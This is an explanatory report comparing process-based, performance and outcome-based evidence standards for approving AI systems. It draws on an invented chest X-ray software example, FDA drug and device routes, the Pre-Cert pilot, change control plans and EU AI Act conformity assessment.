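# Process-based and outcome-based evidence standards for approving AI systems

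## The two standards and the decisions they serve

Approval regulation bars a developer from releasing a product until an authority has judged evidence about it. New medicines and many medical devices reach the market this way, and governments are now debating whether some AI systems should too. The authority has to decide what evidence to accept. It can ask for two kinds, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Process-based evidence covers how the developer designs, tests, documents and manages the system. Outcome-based evidence covers what happens to people when the system is in use, compared with what happens without it.

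In January 2024, John W. Ayers, Nimit Desai and Davey Smith of the University of California San Diego argued bluntly for outcome-based standards in a Viewpoint (a short opinion article) in the medical journal *JAMA*. They were responding to President Biden's executive order on AI, which told the US health department to develop rules on the equity, safety, privacy and quality of AI in health care. According to UC San Diego's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the order did not mention patient outcomes. The three urged rule-makers to "curtail process-centric regulations" and to make companies prove, before sale, that an AI tool makes a clinically important difference to patients. They wanted companies to measure "how patients feel, function, or survive", as quoted in DHInsights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024), through rigorous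 studies such as randomised controlled trials, which assign people, clinics or tasks by chance to use the system or a comparator.

Their example was a chatbot that corresponds with heart failure patients. These patients' outcomes are strongly associated with how well they follow their care plans, so better communication might prevent some deaths or hospital stays. The trial would compare a group receiving standard care with a group that also had the chatbot, and it would enrol enough patients to detect a difference in deaths or in the use of acute care. Interpreting the result would not require inspecting the chatbot's code. The three conceded that such trials would be demanding for industry and that some uses of AI in health care might not need them. A regulator would therefore have to decide which uses do.

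President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the demand has continued. An October 2025 *JAMA* report recommended wider oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and better tools for measuring effectiveness in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*.

In their Viewpoint, Ayers and his colleagues argued for outcome-based evidence, but the most damaging fact they cited was about accuracy. To show what goes wrong without outcome rules, they used the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation checked the software's warnings against patients' records and found that the software missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The evaluation did not measure whether patients died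 less often in hospitals that used the software.

### One imaginary tool, examined three ways

This report uses a separate term, performance evidence, for results that show how accurately a system does a task in a test but don't measure how its use affects people. An example with an invented product and invented figures shows the difference.

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays with possible signs of lung cancer. The software's intended use (the purpose, users and setting for which the company seeks approval) is to help emergency doctors who ordered the X-ray for another reason.

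A regulator who wants process-based evidence sends an auditor to ask where the training images came from, who labelled them, how the engineers listed the ways the software could hurt someone, who signs off a new version and what happens when a hospital complains. If the company passes on every point, the auditor knows that a careful organisation built the software, but not how many cancers the software finds.

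For performance evidence, the company runs the software on 10,000 stored X-rays from patients whose eventual diagnosis it knows. The software flags 90 of the 100 patients who had cancer, a sensitivity of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 who did not. This is a retrospective accuracy test, run long after the patients went home, and no doctor received the flags.

Suppose that in a working hospital, doctors would have spotted 75 of those 90 cancers unaided, so the software adds 15. Staff follow up only ten of the 15, because they have learned to dismiss flags that are usually wrong. Earlier treatment changes the course of the disease for three of those ten patients. But several hundred healthy people also come back for scans, and a few will have a biopsy, which may injure them. Doctors who trust the software may also look less carefully for the ten cancers it missed. Software with 90% sensitivity could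 therefore bring a small benefit, no benefit or a net harm.

To find out which, the regulator could ask for a trial in which researchers randomly assign half of forty hospitals to use the software, then count deaths and biopsy injuries at all forty for several years. These are patient-centred outcomes, results that a patient experiences directly. If the researchers counted only the cancers detected, they would be using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about.

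This gap has occurred with real products. In the early 2000s the US government's health insurance programmes paid extra to encourage computer-aided detection in mammography. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) describes a later study, which found that physicians performed no better with the software than without it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. The paper also discusses a hypothetical case from an FDA discussion paper, in which a company retrains a bedside alarm to sound 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms. The new version is better by these measures, but nurses and doctors who see an alarm and then a stable patient for a quarter of an hour may start to discount the alarm.

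A retrospective accuracy test is therefore neither a process audit nor an outcome trial, although people in these debates often count it as one or the other. Ayers, Desai and Smith treated such tests as process evidence when they listed a battery of regulator-selected tests among the burdens of process-centric regulation, and as outcome evidence when they used an accuracy test to show what outcome rules would have caught. A company that advertises its product's sensitivity as proof that the product saves lives also wrongly presents an accuracy test as outcome evidence, for commercial reasons. The confusion matters because accuracy tests are a main source of evidence on medical AI in the United States, where most such products arrive by 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already sold.

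### What drug approval requires

Ayers and his colleagues presented drug regulation as the model. In phase 1 of human trials, researchers give a new drug to people for the first time, mainly to check its safety. In phase 2, they look for a workable dose and early signs of effect. The large late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval are called pivotal trials.

A pivotal trial normally has a comparator, either a placebo or an existing treatment, because many patients get better or worse whatever they take. The investigators also fix the endpoint, the outcome they will judge the treatment by, before they see any data. Otherwise, a company could measure twenty outcomes and report the one that came out well by luck. Prasad and Makary (2026) argue in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that these features matter more than the number of trials. Makary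 headed the FDA at the time, and Prasad headed its centre for biological products. Four trials with a poor comparator can mislead as easily as one, and the two acknowledged criticism that the agency had let companies test new drugs against control drugs that Americans no longer take.

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean two pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism, results from related drugs or records from ordinary care, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Prasad and Makary made this the default in February 2026, and in June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence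 of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. Under the draft, a company that relies on one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

Practice changed well before the policy did. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. European regulators are less willing to make that the norm. They have accepted single-trial applications since 2001 if the result is exceptionally compelling, but in September 2026 their leadership argued against a "rigid, default position", as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal"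 Trial And Clinical Supply* reports. Because the standard varies between regulators and has changed over time, anyone who proposes "the drug standard" for AI needs to specify which version they mean.

The drug standard isn't purely outcome-based either. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 based on patients' blood counts, a surrogate endpoint. National cancer statistics later showed that mortality fell dramatically as doctors adopted the drug. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib as a success, but they would still consider asking for a second trial when a drug affects only a surrogate.

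Drug regulation also relies heavily on process-based evidence. Companies must submit data on a drug's chemistry and manufacturing even for the earliest human trials, as FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes, and FDA inspectors visit factories. A trial shows that the tablets tested worked, but only control of the factory gives reason to think that next year's tablets will be the same. Trials also depend on sound procedure, because a result is less convincing if a clinic stores the drug too warm or hands out the wrong kit.

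### The two errors

Evidence standards exist because an approver can make two errors. The first is releasing a system that is harmful, or a useless one that displaces better care. The second is withholding a useful system.

Requiring two successful trials instead of one makes the FDA less likely to approve a drug that does nothing, but more likely to reject one that works. By convention, a trial of an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by luck. Requiring two successes cuts that chance to about 0.06% (0.025 × 0.025), which Prasad and Makary express as a drop from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If a drug works and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting its effect, the FDA wrongly rejects it 10% of the time when one success is required. When two are required, the rate rises to 19%, because the chance that both trials succeed is only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

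Delay adds to the second error even when approval is eventually granted. Gibson Dunn estimated that a second pivotal trial typically costs $50 million to $500 million and takes two to four years. Patients who would have benefited go without the treatment during those years, and some companies never start the process.

The imaginary X-ray software involves the same trade-off. If the regulator approves it after an audit alone, hospitals may spend years using a program that helps nobody. If the regulator insists on the forty-hospital trial and the software does help, three patients in every 10,000 lose that help while the trial runs. The company could also have improved the program several times before the trial's results came out. Gerke and colleagues noted that the FDA would probably want another round of review when an algorithm changed, and they expected makers to hold back updates as a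 result. The second error also harms patients who get last year's version because a better one is awaiting review.

### Rules on management, technology and performance

Scholars of regulation considered a similar choice for food plants and chemical works long before medical AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classified rules by the stage at which the government intervenes in a firm's work. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to the firm's output, and sets a result that the firm must reach by any means it chooses. A management-based rule applies when the firm plans, and requires it to study its own risks and write its own procedures for controlling them.

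Their food example shows how a management-based rule works. US inspectors had long checked meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, identifies the points where it can control them, sets and monitors a limit for each point, and records and corrects any breach. The department does not choose the limits. It also does not approve the plan in advance, so a management-based rule need not be an approval rule. Inspectors can still read the records and take their own samples.

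Coglianese and Lazer considered performance-based rules workable where the government can cheaply measure the result it cares about, or a close proxy. They held that the government can prescribe technology where firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly. They saw the strongest justification for management-based rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ.

They use "performance-based" both for a rule that limits actual injuries and for a rule that requires a product to pass a safety test. The term therefore covers both outcome-based evidence and performance evidence, the two kinds distinguished in the X-ray example.

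Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, applied the scheme to AI, and their advice was nearly the opposite of Ayers, Desai and Smith's. They argued that AI systems differ too much in their construction and uses, and change too fast, for a fixed set of design standards or uniform performance tests, so the law should mainly require firms to manage their own risks under continuous human oversight. They made an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can reasonably face the same test as any other brake.

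That exception narrows the disagreement considerably. A chatbot for heart-failure patients has a defined set of users and a result that hospitals already record, so a trial that someone might be willing to fund could show a regulator whether it works. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test in a trial, which is one objection to drug-style approval of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The case for management-based rules is stronger for such systems, but it depends on a condition in Coglianese and Lazer's original article, that the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. Otherwise, they expected, firms would probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

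## Evidence from how the developer works

A regulator who lets firms write their own safety plans has to check that the plans are serious and that staff follow them. In this process assessment, an assessor reads the firm's records, interviews the people responsible for them, and traces a few past decisions from beginning to end.

### What an assessor examines

The assessor of the imaginary X-ray software would probably start with the risk file, where the engineers estimate how likely and how serious each possible harm is and record what they did to reduce it. One entry might describe a doctor who sees no flag on an X-ray and stops looking for a tumour. If the company's answer is to train doctors, the assessor would ask for the training material and an attendance list.

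To review data governance, the assessor asks whether the company had permission to use each batch of images and how the labellers settled disagreements. They also compare the patients in the images with those in the emergency departments where the company plans to sell the software. If nearly all the images came from two university hospitals, the company needs a reason to think it will work elsewhere.

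The engineers should have set the test plan's pass mark before they ran the test, and they should have kept the test images away from the people training the model. Dated records can show whether they did both. The assessor also asks about failed tests, because a company with no record of any failure has probably left something out.

To check change control, the assessor picks the latest version and finds out who asked for the change, which tests the engineers repeated, who approved the release and whether the company could have gone back to the old version. All of these questions involve staff responsibilities. Someone must have the authority to stop a release, and an assessor can learn a lot by asking that person when they last did so.

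The law determines who carries out the assessment. The FDA sends its own inspectors to device makers. The European Union relies on organisations called notified bodies, which are often private companies. National governments designate them, and manufacturers pay them. For many AI systems, EU law lets the company's own staff carry out the assessment.

A pass certifies that the firm had suitable procedures at the time and followed them in the cases the assessor sampled, but not that the product is good. For example, the X-ray company's records could be in perfect order if it set its pass mark at 60% sensitivity and the software reached 61%.

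### The precertification pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began piloting Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, the closest thing so far to a test of approving developers instead of products. Congress had created the basic system for regulating medical devices in 1976, with hardware in mind, and the FDA thought it too slow for software that changes constantly. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", a phrase repeated in the FDA's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). A company that passed would get a shorter review for its software, or possibly none for some low-risk products. In return, it would monitor how its products performed in use.

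Nine organisations took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, as well as much smaller ones such as Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software. The FDA stopped at nine because a US agency needs permission from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

The main exercise was the excellence appraisal. The company and the FDA first agreed which part of the organisation was seeking precertification and which products would serve as examples. A team then spent three or four days on the appraisal, either at the company or at FDA headquarters. According to a 2019 FDA progress update, each team had at least a software expert, a clinical expert, a premarket reviewer, a compliance expert and a business operations expert. Company staff took the team through the life of a product, showed them the figures they used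 to tell whether each step was working, and explained how those figures affected decisions. The team did not conduct a traditional audit of whether staff followed company procedures. During the pandemic, the FDA tried collecting most of the evidence remotely and found this useful too, although the in-person appraisals had gone considerably deeper.

Some companies the FDA saw could show that they followed their documented procedures. More mature companies also collected figures on how well those procedures worked, and the most mature could point to specific occasions when they had used the figures to improve a process or a device. The FDA concluded that such figures were more informative than the written procedures alone. It gathered 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the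 earlier version).

The FDA first used software it had already reviewed to test whether an appraisal could replace part of ordinary review. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary from their site visits and public comments, and combined it with extracts from the original submissions. They then asked experienced reviewers whether this material was enough to reach a decision. The FDA reported in 2019 that the reviewers generally said it was. The agency did not report how often the mock decisions matched the original ones, which weakens this evidence.

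By 2022 the FDA was more critical of the summaries. It concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further, or a detailed report to study alongside the product. High-level summaries "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. For example, a reviewer who reads that a company tests its software thoroughly still doesn't know whether the tests covered the fault that worries them.

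For the prospective comparison, the FDA used software that companies were submitting through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. Each product went through ordinary review, which alone determined the FDA's decision. Reviewers also worked in stages from a mock streamlined package, with some of the software documentation hidden. According to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the amount of hidden material they needed to reach a comparable result varied. The agency judged that the documents connecting the software's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance were essential.

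The FDA also looked at what companies measured after release. Companies commonly tracked product use, software performance and how quickly they dealt with safety risks, but it had more trouble finding measures of health benefit. It seems a company can run a mature development process without knowing whether patients are better off.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law. Most of its reasons concerned the law or the small sample. It had limited formal testing to De Novo submissions, and the few companies in the pilot produced few suitable devices. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it may also set special controls, which are rules that later devices of the same type must meet. Controls written for the pilot would therefore have bound manufacturers outside it. The agency also couldn't make participants provide more than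 the law already required, and it struggled to compare the information they volunteered.

Unlike those obstacles, some of the FDA's other findings bear on whether approving developers is a good idea. The agency found that an appraisal could not replace product-specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It did think appraisals could shorten reviews, since one account of a company's development practices can be used for many products. These findings are provisional, because the agency ran the early appraisals without fixing criteria in advance and admitted that the results were less specific than regulatory decisions would need.

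The FDA's report on the pilot also took as a premise that consistent and rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software, which is the claim a sceptic would most want tested. To test it, the agency would have had to appraise companies with good and bad processes, then compare recalls or patients' health across their products. It couldn't make that comparison because it had aimed the pilot at companies with a strong quality culture.

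### Approving the method for future updates

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress passed a law allowing a narrower approach. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 authorised predetermined change control plans, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) Guide* explains. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new submission for each one.

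The FDA's current guidance on AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025 to update a December 2024 version. It covers 510(k) clearance, the De Novo route and premarket approval, the most demanding route. In the plan, the manufacturer first describes the specific changes, then sets out in a modification protocol how it will develop, validate and release them. The 2024 version organizes this protocol under four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer also weighs the benefits and risks of the changes in an impact assessment and explains how it will control the risks.

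The X-ray company, for example, might plan to retrain its software every six months on images from more hospitals. Its protocol would name the sources of the new images and reserve a set of X-rays that the engineers never use for training. Each new version would have to find at least 90% of the cancers in that set, with no more false alarms than before, and the company would not release a version that failed. If the company wanted the software to order scans without a doctor, it would have to apply to the FDA again, because that change goes beyond the approved use. The guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

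Small details of a protocol, such as which earlier version each update is compared with, can matter a lot. Suppose the company allowed each version's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, to make room for chance variation in the test. After nine updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 81% without breaching the protocol. The company could prevent this by comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

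A change control plan is process evidence with performance tests built in. The FDA approves a method that includes a pass mark for every update. This does much to solve the problem of held-back updates that Gerke and colleagues foresaw, but it does less to address how people respond to a device. For example, the retrained bedside alarm would pass a protocol that tested only sensitivity and false alarms, even if nurses had begun to ignore it.

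In a study of AI devices from 2023 to 2025, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies process rules to a much wider range of products. It treats a system as high-risk in two situations. One is that the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, for which EU law already requires outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. The other is that its use appears in a list in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment against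 these requirements:

| Article | What the provider must do | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Process, including a duty to test |
| 10 | Record where data came from, check it for bias, and use data that represents the intended setting well enough | Process |
| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Process and design |
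| 13 and 14 | Give users clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Design |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance |
| 17 | Run a quality management system that covers design, testing, data, changes and staff responsibilities | Process |

Only Article 15 is mainly about performance, and the Act gives no figure for what level is appropriate. The provider chooses the thresholds for the tests under Article 9. None of these articles requires evidence that people fare better with the system than without it. The maker of an AI medical device must also carry out a clinical evaluation, but that requirement comes from the EU's separate law on medical devices.

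For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses itself under Article 43. Its staff check the quality management system against Article 17 and the technical documentation against the other requirements, and confirm that they built the system as documented. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, showing that the product meets EU rules. No authority judges the evidence before release, so the Act is not approval regulation for these systems.

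The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and it can demand further tests or run its own. When AI is part of a regulated product, the provider follows the usual procedure for that product. A notified body that assesses an AI medical device therefore checks it against the AI Act in the same assessment.

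The Act has its own version of a change control plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes the provider specified in the original documentation do not count as substantial.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies, not only the smallest, use a simplified quality management system. Under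 certain conditions, it allows notified bodies that already assess regulated products to assess high-risk AI in them for 18 months without first obtaining a separate designation under the Act.

These harmonised standards are technical documents that turn a legal duty into detailed requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard was available by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. This standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. Companies can therefore follow an official standard for managing their work, but not yet one for how accurate their products should be. If there is still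 no such standard when the rules apply, providers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body unless the Commission issues specifications of its own.

The delay did not satisfy critics of the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, objected to the form of the rules. It argued that the Act is over-inclusive because it fixes procedures that may not suit the real risks of a particular use, and under-inclusive because it misses risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

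Reed and colleagues make a more convincing case for under-inclusiveness than for over-inclusiveness. They pointed out that AI that generates deepfakes does not fit neatly into the high-risk categories, so the most demanding duties do not apply to it. The EU in effect conceded part of this point in the 2026 amendments, when legislators cited developments since the Act's adoption and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Their example of over-inclusiveness was that a requirement suited to credit scoring might be inappropriate for moderating content on online platforms. But Annex III does not list content moderation, and Article 9 requires each provider to work out the risks of its own system, which leaves more room for differences between uses than their criticism implies.

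### How much a pass is worth

The best argument for process evidence is that a regulator can have it before anyone uses the product. The forty-hospital trial of the X-ray software could not start until hospitals had the software, and it would then take several years. The risk file and test records exist on the first day. For some harms, regulators cannot wait for outcomes, which is one reason aviation authorities examine how companies develop flight software.

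Process evidence also remains relevant after updates better than trial results do. If the company retrains its software after the trial, the result strictly applies only to a version that hospitals no longer use. But the company's way of checking new versions has not changed, so a regulator who has examined it has some reason to expect the next version to be as good as the last. Drug regulators inspect factories for the same reason. However, if the original software helped nobody, good change control may preserve a useless product.

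The main objection to relying on process evidence alone is that an assessor examines what happens inside the company, while much of the benefit of medical software depends on what doctors do with it. For example, an audit of the manufacturer would probably not have revealed the trouble with computer-aided mammography.

A narrower objection is that assessors may check only the paperwork. Reed and colleagues argued that the AI Act encourages this, since a regulator can verify that a company ran a test or filed a document without judging whether doing so was useful. Whether compliance makes a system safer then depends on how well legislators predicted which procedures would prevent harm. The FDA's preference for figures over written procedures partly answers this objection, but it requires assessors who know enough to distinguish meaningful figures from merely convenient ones.

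Firms may also have reasons to avoid looking closely for problems, because close monitoring creates records that a regulator can later use against them, and a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues described this incentive and gave an example of poor compliance from another field. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments by online platforms and found that many had left out important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. Coglianese and Lazer expected this difficulty wherever a regulator cannot make firms take the public goal seriously.

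Regulators can end up examining procedures even when the law imposes duties to achieve results. Data protection law and UK financial regulation both hold firms responsible for results, but Reed and colleagues observed that regulators publish guidance on how to comply and then tend to go easier on firms that followed it. This turns the duty into something closer to due diligence.

Process evidence is more useful for rejecting a product than for approving one. If the X-ray company cannot say where its test images came from, the regulator has good reason to distrust the 90% sensitivity figure and every later figure from the same team. If the company can, the regulator may reasonably believe the figure, but still has to decide whether 90% is good enough and whether finding those cancers helps patients.

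## Evidence from accuracy tests: the US record on medical AI

The FDA usually decides whether 90% sensitivity is good enough by comparing a new product with those already on sale. If an older product finds about as many cancers and doctors use it for the same purpose, the maker can normally sell the new one. The maker does not have to show that either product helps patients.

### Three routes to market

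The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which companies can sell without applying to the FDA first. Class III covers the riskiest, such as pacemakers. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) found that 98.8% of the AI products on the FDA's public list were in class II, between the two.

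A class II device usually takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker claims that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a guide by FDA staff (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lists intended use, design, performance and safety among the points of comparison. The maker also has to meet any special controls for that type of device, which can include particular tests.

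A maker whose device has no predicate can use the De Novo route, and must show that the FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later makers can use the device as a predicate. Premarket approval, for class III devices, comes closest to the drug standard because the maker must supply clinical evidence that the product itself is safe and effective. The FDA "approves" only devices that go through premarket approval and "clears" those that take the 510(k) route, although companies and journalists often call all of them FDA-approved.

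Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many AI products had taken each route, using the FDA's list as it stood in October 2026:

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | AI listings, 1995 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 |
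| De Novo | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the FDA's controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

The list has 1,614 entries, but a company gets a new entry each time it obtains clearance for a new version. Alshahrani put the number of distinct devices at about 1,195. The list grew by 335 authorisations in 2025.

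Companies have good reason to prefer the 510(k) route, which is faster than De Novo. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied the 168 AI devices then listed for 2024 and found that the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear a 510(k) device and 372 days to grant a De Novo request.

### What equivalence carries forward

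A 510(k) comparison shows only that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, as *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains. Suppose the maker of product A proved its accuracy but never tested whether patients benefited. The maker of product B then shows that B is as accurate as A, and the maker of C shows that C is as accurate as B. Both comparisons may be sound, but no one has shown that any of the three products benefits patients.

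The products in a chain can also be very different. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives the example of a test cleared in 2008 that uses gene activity in a tumour to identify where in the body the cancer began. Its predicate was a 2005 program that helped doctors diagnose autoimmune disease, and that program's predicate was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. The three products' common feature was that a computer compared a sample with a database.

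Chains of predicates can grow long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes and found that a typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Almarie and colleagues looked back only one generation for AI devices. The typical predicate had been on the market for just over two years, and 50 of the 141 different predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Some of the 50 may still contain AI, because the list is incomplete. If a predicate is conventional software, its safety record is weak evidence of how an AI model will behave when a hospital buys a new scanner.

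Clearance by equivalence can pass on requirements, as well as gaps in evidence, from earlier devices to later ones. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts a stroke team when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. This created a new device category, in which companies have since obtained 85 clearances, according to Alshahrani. The category's special controls apply to all of them. If the FDA had required evidence about patients' recovery from the first maker and written that requirement into the controls, later makers would have had to meet it too.

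### Inside an accuracy test

To measure the sensitivity of the imaginary X-ray software, the company starts by collecting stored X-rays. Petrick and colleagues advise developers to take them from different patients and different hospitals than the training images. If the engineers split one hospital's images at random into a training set and a test set, both sets share that hospital's machines and habits, and the software will probably score better than it would elsewhere. Testing on data from places or times not used in development is called external validation.

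Each X-ray then needs a reference label, which the company uses as the correct answer when it scores the software. The label might come from a biopsy, the patient's later records or a panel of radiologists. All of these have weaknesses. Doctors take biopsies only from patients they already suspect of having cancer, so a tumour that everyone missed may be labelled as a healthy lung. If radiologists supply the labels, the test measures agreement with radiologists, including their mistakes. Labels also don't distinguish a slow tumour that would never have harmed the patient from a lethal one. Software that writes free text is even harder to score because there may be no single correct answer. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices, including before they are sold.

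The software gives every X-ray a score, and the company chooses a cut-off above which it raises a flag. The cut-off in the earlier example gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning the software correctly did not flag 9,405 of the 9,900 patients without cancer. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. Companies therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarises performance at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Perfect software would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

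The number of cancers in the test limits how precisely it can measure sensitivity. If the software found 90 of 100 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. If only ten of those patients were under 50 and the software found nine of their cancers, the plausible range for that group would be 60% to 98%.

The tests described so far don't involve doctors. When a clinician has to interpret the output, the FDA generally requires a reader study as well. The company might ask 12 radiologists to read 300 X-rays, once with the software's flags and once without, and compare the results. The statisticians have to allow for differences between radiologists as well as between patients, since a program that helps these 12 may not help other radiologists.

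A reader study comes closer to real care than a test of the software alone, but it is still performance evidence because the radiologists' decisions don't affect any patient. The radiologists often see the image without the patient's history or other test results, and the company often adds extra cases of disease so that it needs fewer X-rays. Petrick and colleagues describe this as a trade-off because the design isolates what the software adds but doesn't show how well doctors perform in ordinary practice. Some companies have gone further and supported applications for colonoscopy software with prospective studies, in which doctors examined new patients with or without the software's help.

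### What the public record contains

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. Clinical performance studies were reported for 505 devices, or 56%. For another 218, the submission stated explicitly that no such study had been done. For the remaining 180, the documents did not make clear whether there had been one.

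Even where there was a study, the documents often left out basic facts. Windecker and colleagues identified 193 retrospective studies, 41 prospective ones without randomisation and 12 randomised ones, but could not find the design of the other 259. Some of these may have been randomised, though a company that had paid for a randomised trial would have had good reason to mention it. Only 183 of the 505 devices had a published sensitivity figure, and some combined a high AUC with very low sensitivity or specificity. Reporting was not much better in the 2024 group that Almarie and colleagues studied, where the public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity for 29% of the devices.

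The FDA sees more evidence than its public summaries show. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying in 2024 that the devices on its list had met its premarket requirements, including a check that the studies were suitably diverse. A study missing from a public summary may therefore be in the agency's files, but that is little use to a hospital deciding which product to buy.

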